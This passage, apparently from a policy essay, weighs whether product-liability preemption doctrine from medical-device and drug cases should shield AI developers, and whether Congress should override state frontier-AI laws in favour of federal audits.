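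The results differed mostly because of what Congress had written, so Congress could choose either result for AI. The case for following *Riegel* is that a regulator weighs a product's benefits to everyone, while a jury sees one badly injured person. Juries in different states might also demand different designs.

*Wyeth* is the better model for now. Eight evaluators working full-time for a month would spend about 1,200 hours on Heron, but AI tests miss dangerous abilities much more easily than engineers miss a weak catheter, and Heron may change soon after approval. Larkfield, like a drug manufacturer, can add safeguards as soon as it learns of a danger, and it should have a reason to do so.

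A narrower protection would still be fair. If the regulator had examined a particular safeguard and ordered Larkfield to use it, a jury shouldn't punish Larkfield for obeying. Larkfield should lose the protection if it withheld test results, or if it later learned that the safeguard was failing and didn't tell the regulator.

### Should Congress stop the states from regulating AI?

The disputes over devices and drugs were about preempting lawsuits, but Congress has mostly argued about preempting state AI statutes. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

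The June 2026 draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, which preceded the FRONTIER Act, offered the states' critics a better trade. It would have blocked any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years and, in return, set up federal reporting and audits. The draft exempted generally applicable laws, so ordinary negligence claims would probably have survived. But *Riegel* shows that a court can treat a damages award as a state requirement, so a preemption clause should address such claims explicitly.

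Bullock thought the draft's federal framework was the best yet proposed but would have rejected the bill because of this clause. The clause defined development to include training, fine-tuning and deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. It would therefore have covered the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, as well as parts of a Texas law against building systems to produce child sexual abuse material. Laws on children's chatbots might have been covered too, if companies could comply only by changing how they train a model. Careful wording may not have been enough for states to avoid this. Bullock cites a 2012 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on certain meat sales because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do.

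Supporters of preemption have two good arguments. Companies want one set of rules, and TechNet warned that states could adopt incompatible "best practices". Federal agencies also have more expertise than states. Bullock, who wants narrower preemption, expects the Illinois audit to favour lenient auditors because the state has no explicit power to write detailed audit rules.

However, different rules don't always conflict. A developer that meets New York's deadline for reporting an incident has also met California's longer one. The three frontier laws are similar enough that a large developer can probably comply with all of them at little cost.

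The stronger objection is that a three-year freeze starting in 2026 would have stopped states from passing laws in response to whatever models did in 2027 and 2028. Congress could have acted instead, but it has had much more trouble passing AI laws than the states have. Bullock warned that the country might get stuck with rules designed for the models of 2026.

By December, none of the three main federal bills would have overridden stronger state laws. Preemption could easily return, though, since Obernolte has long favoured it. If it does, Congress could let each state duty lapse only when a working federal equivalent replaces it. Illinois would then keep its yearly audit of a developer until a federally licensed verifier had assessed that developer, so a delay in Washington wouldn't leave the developer unchecked.
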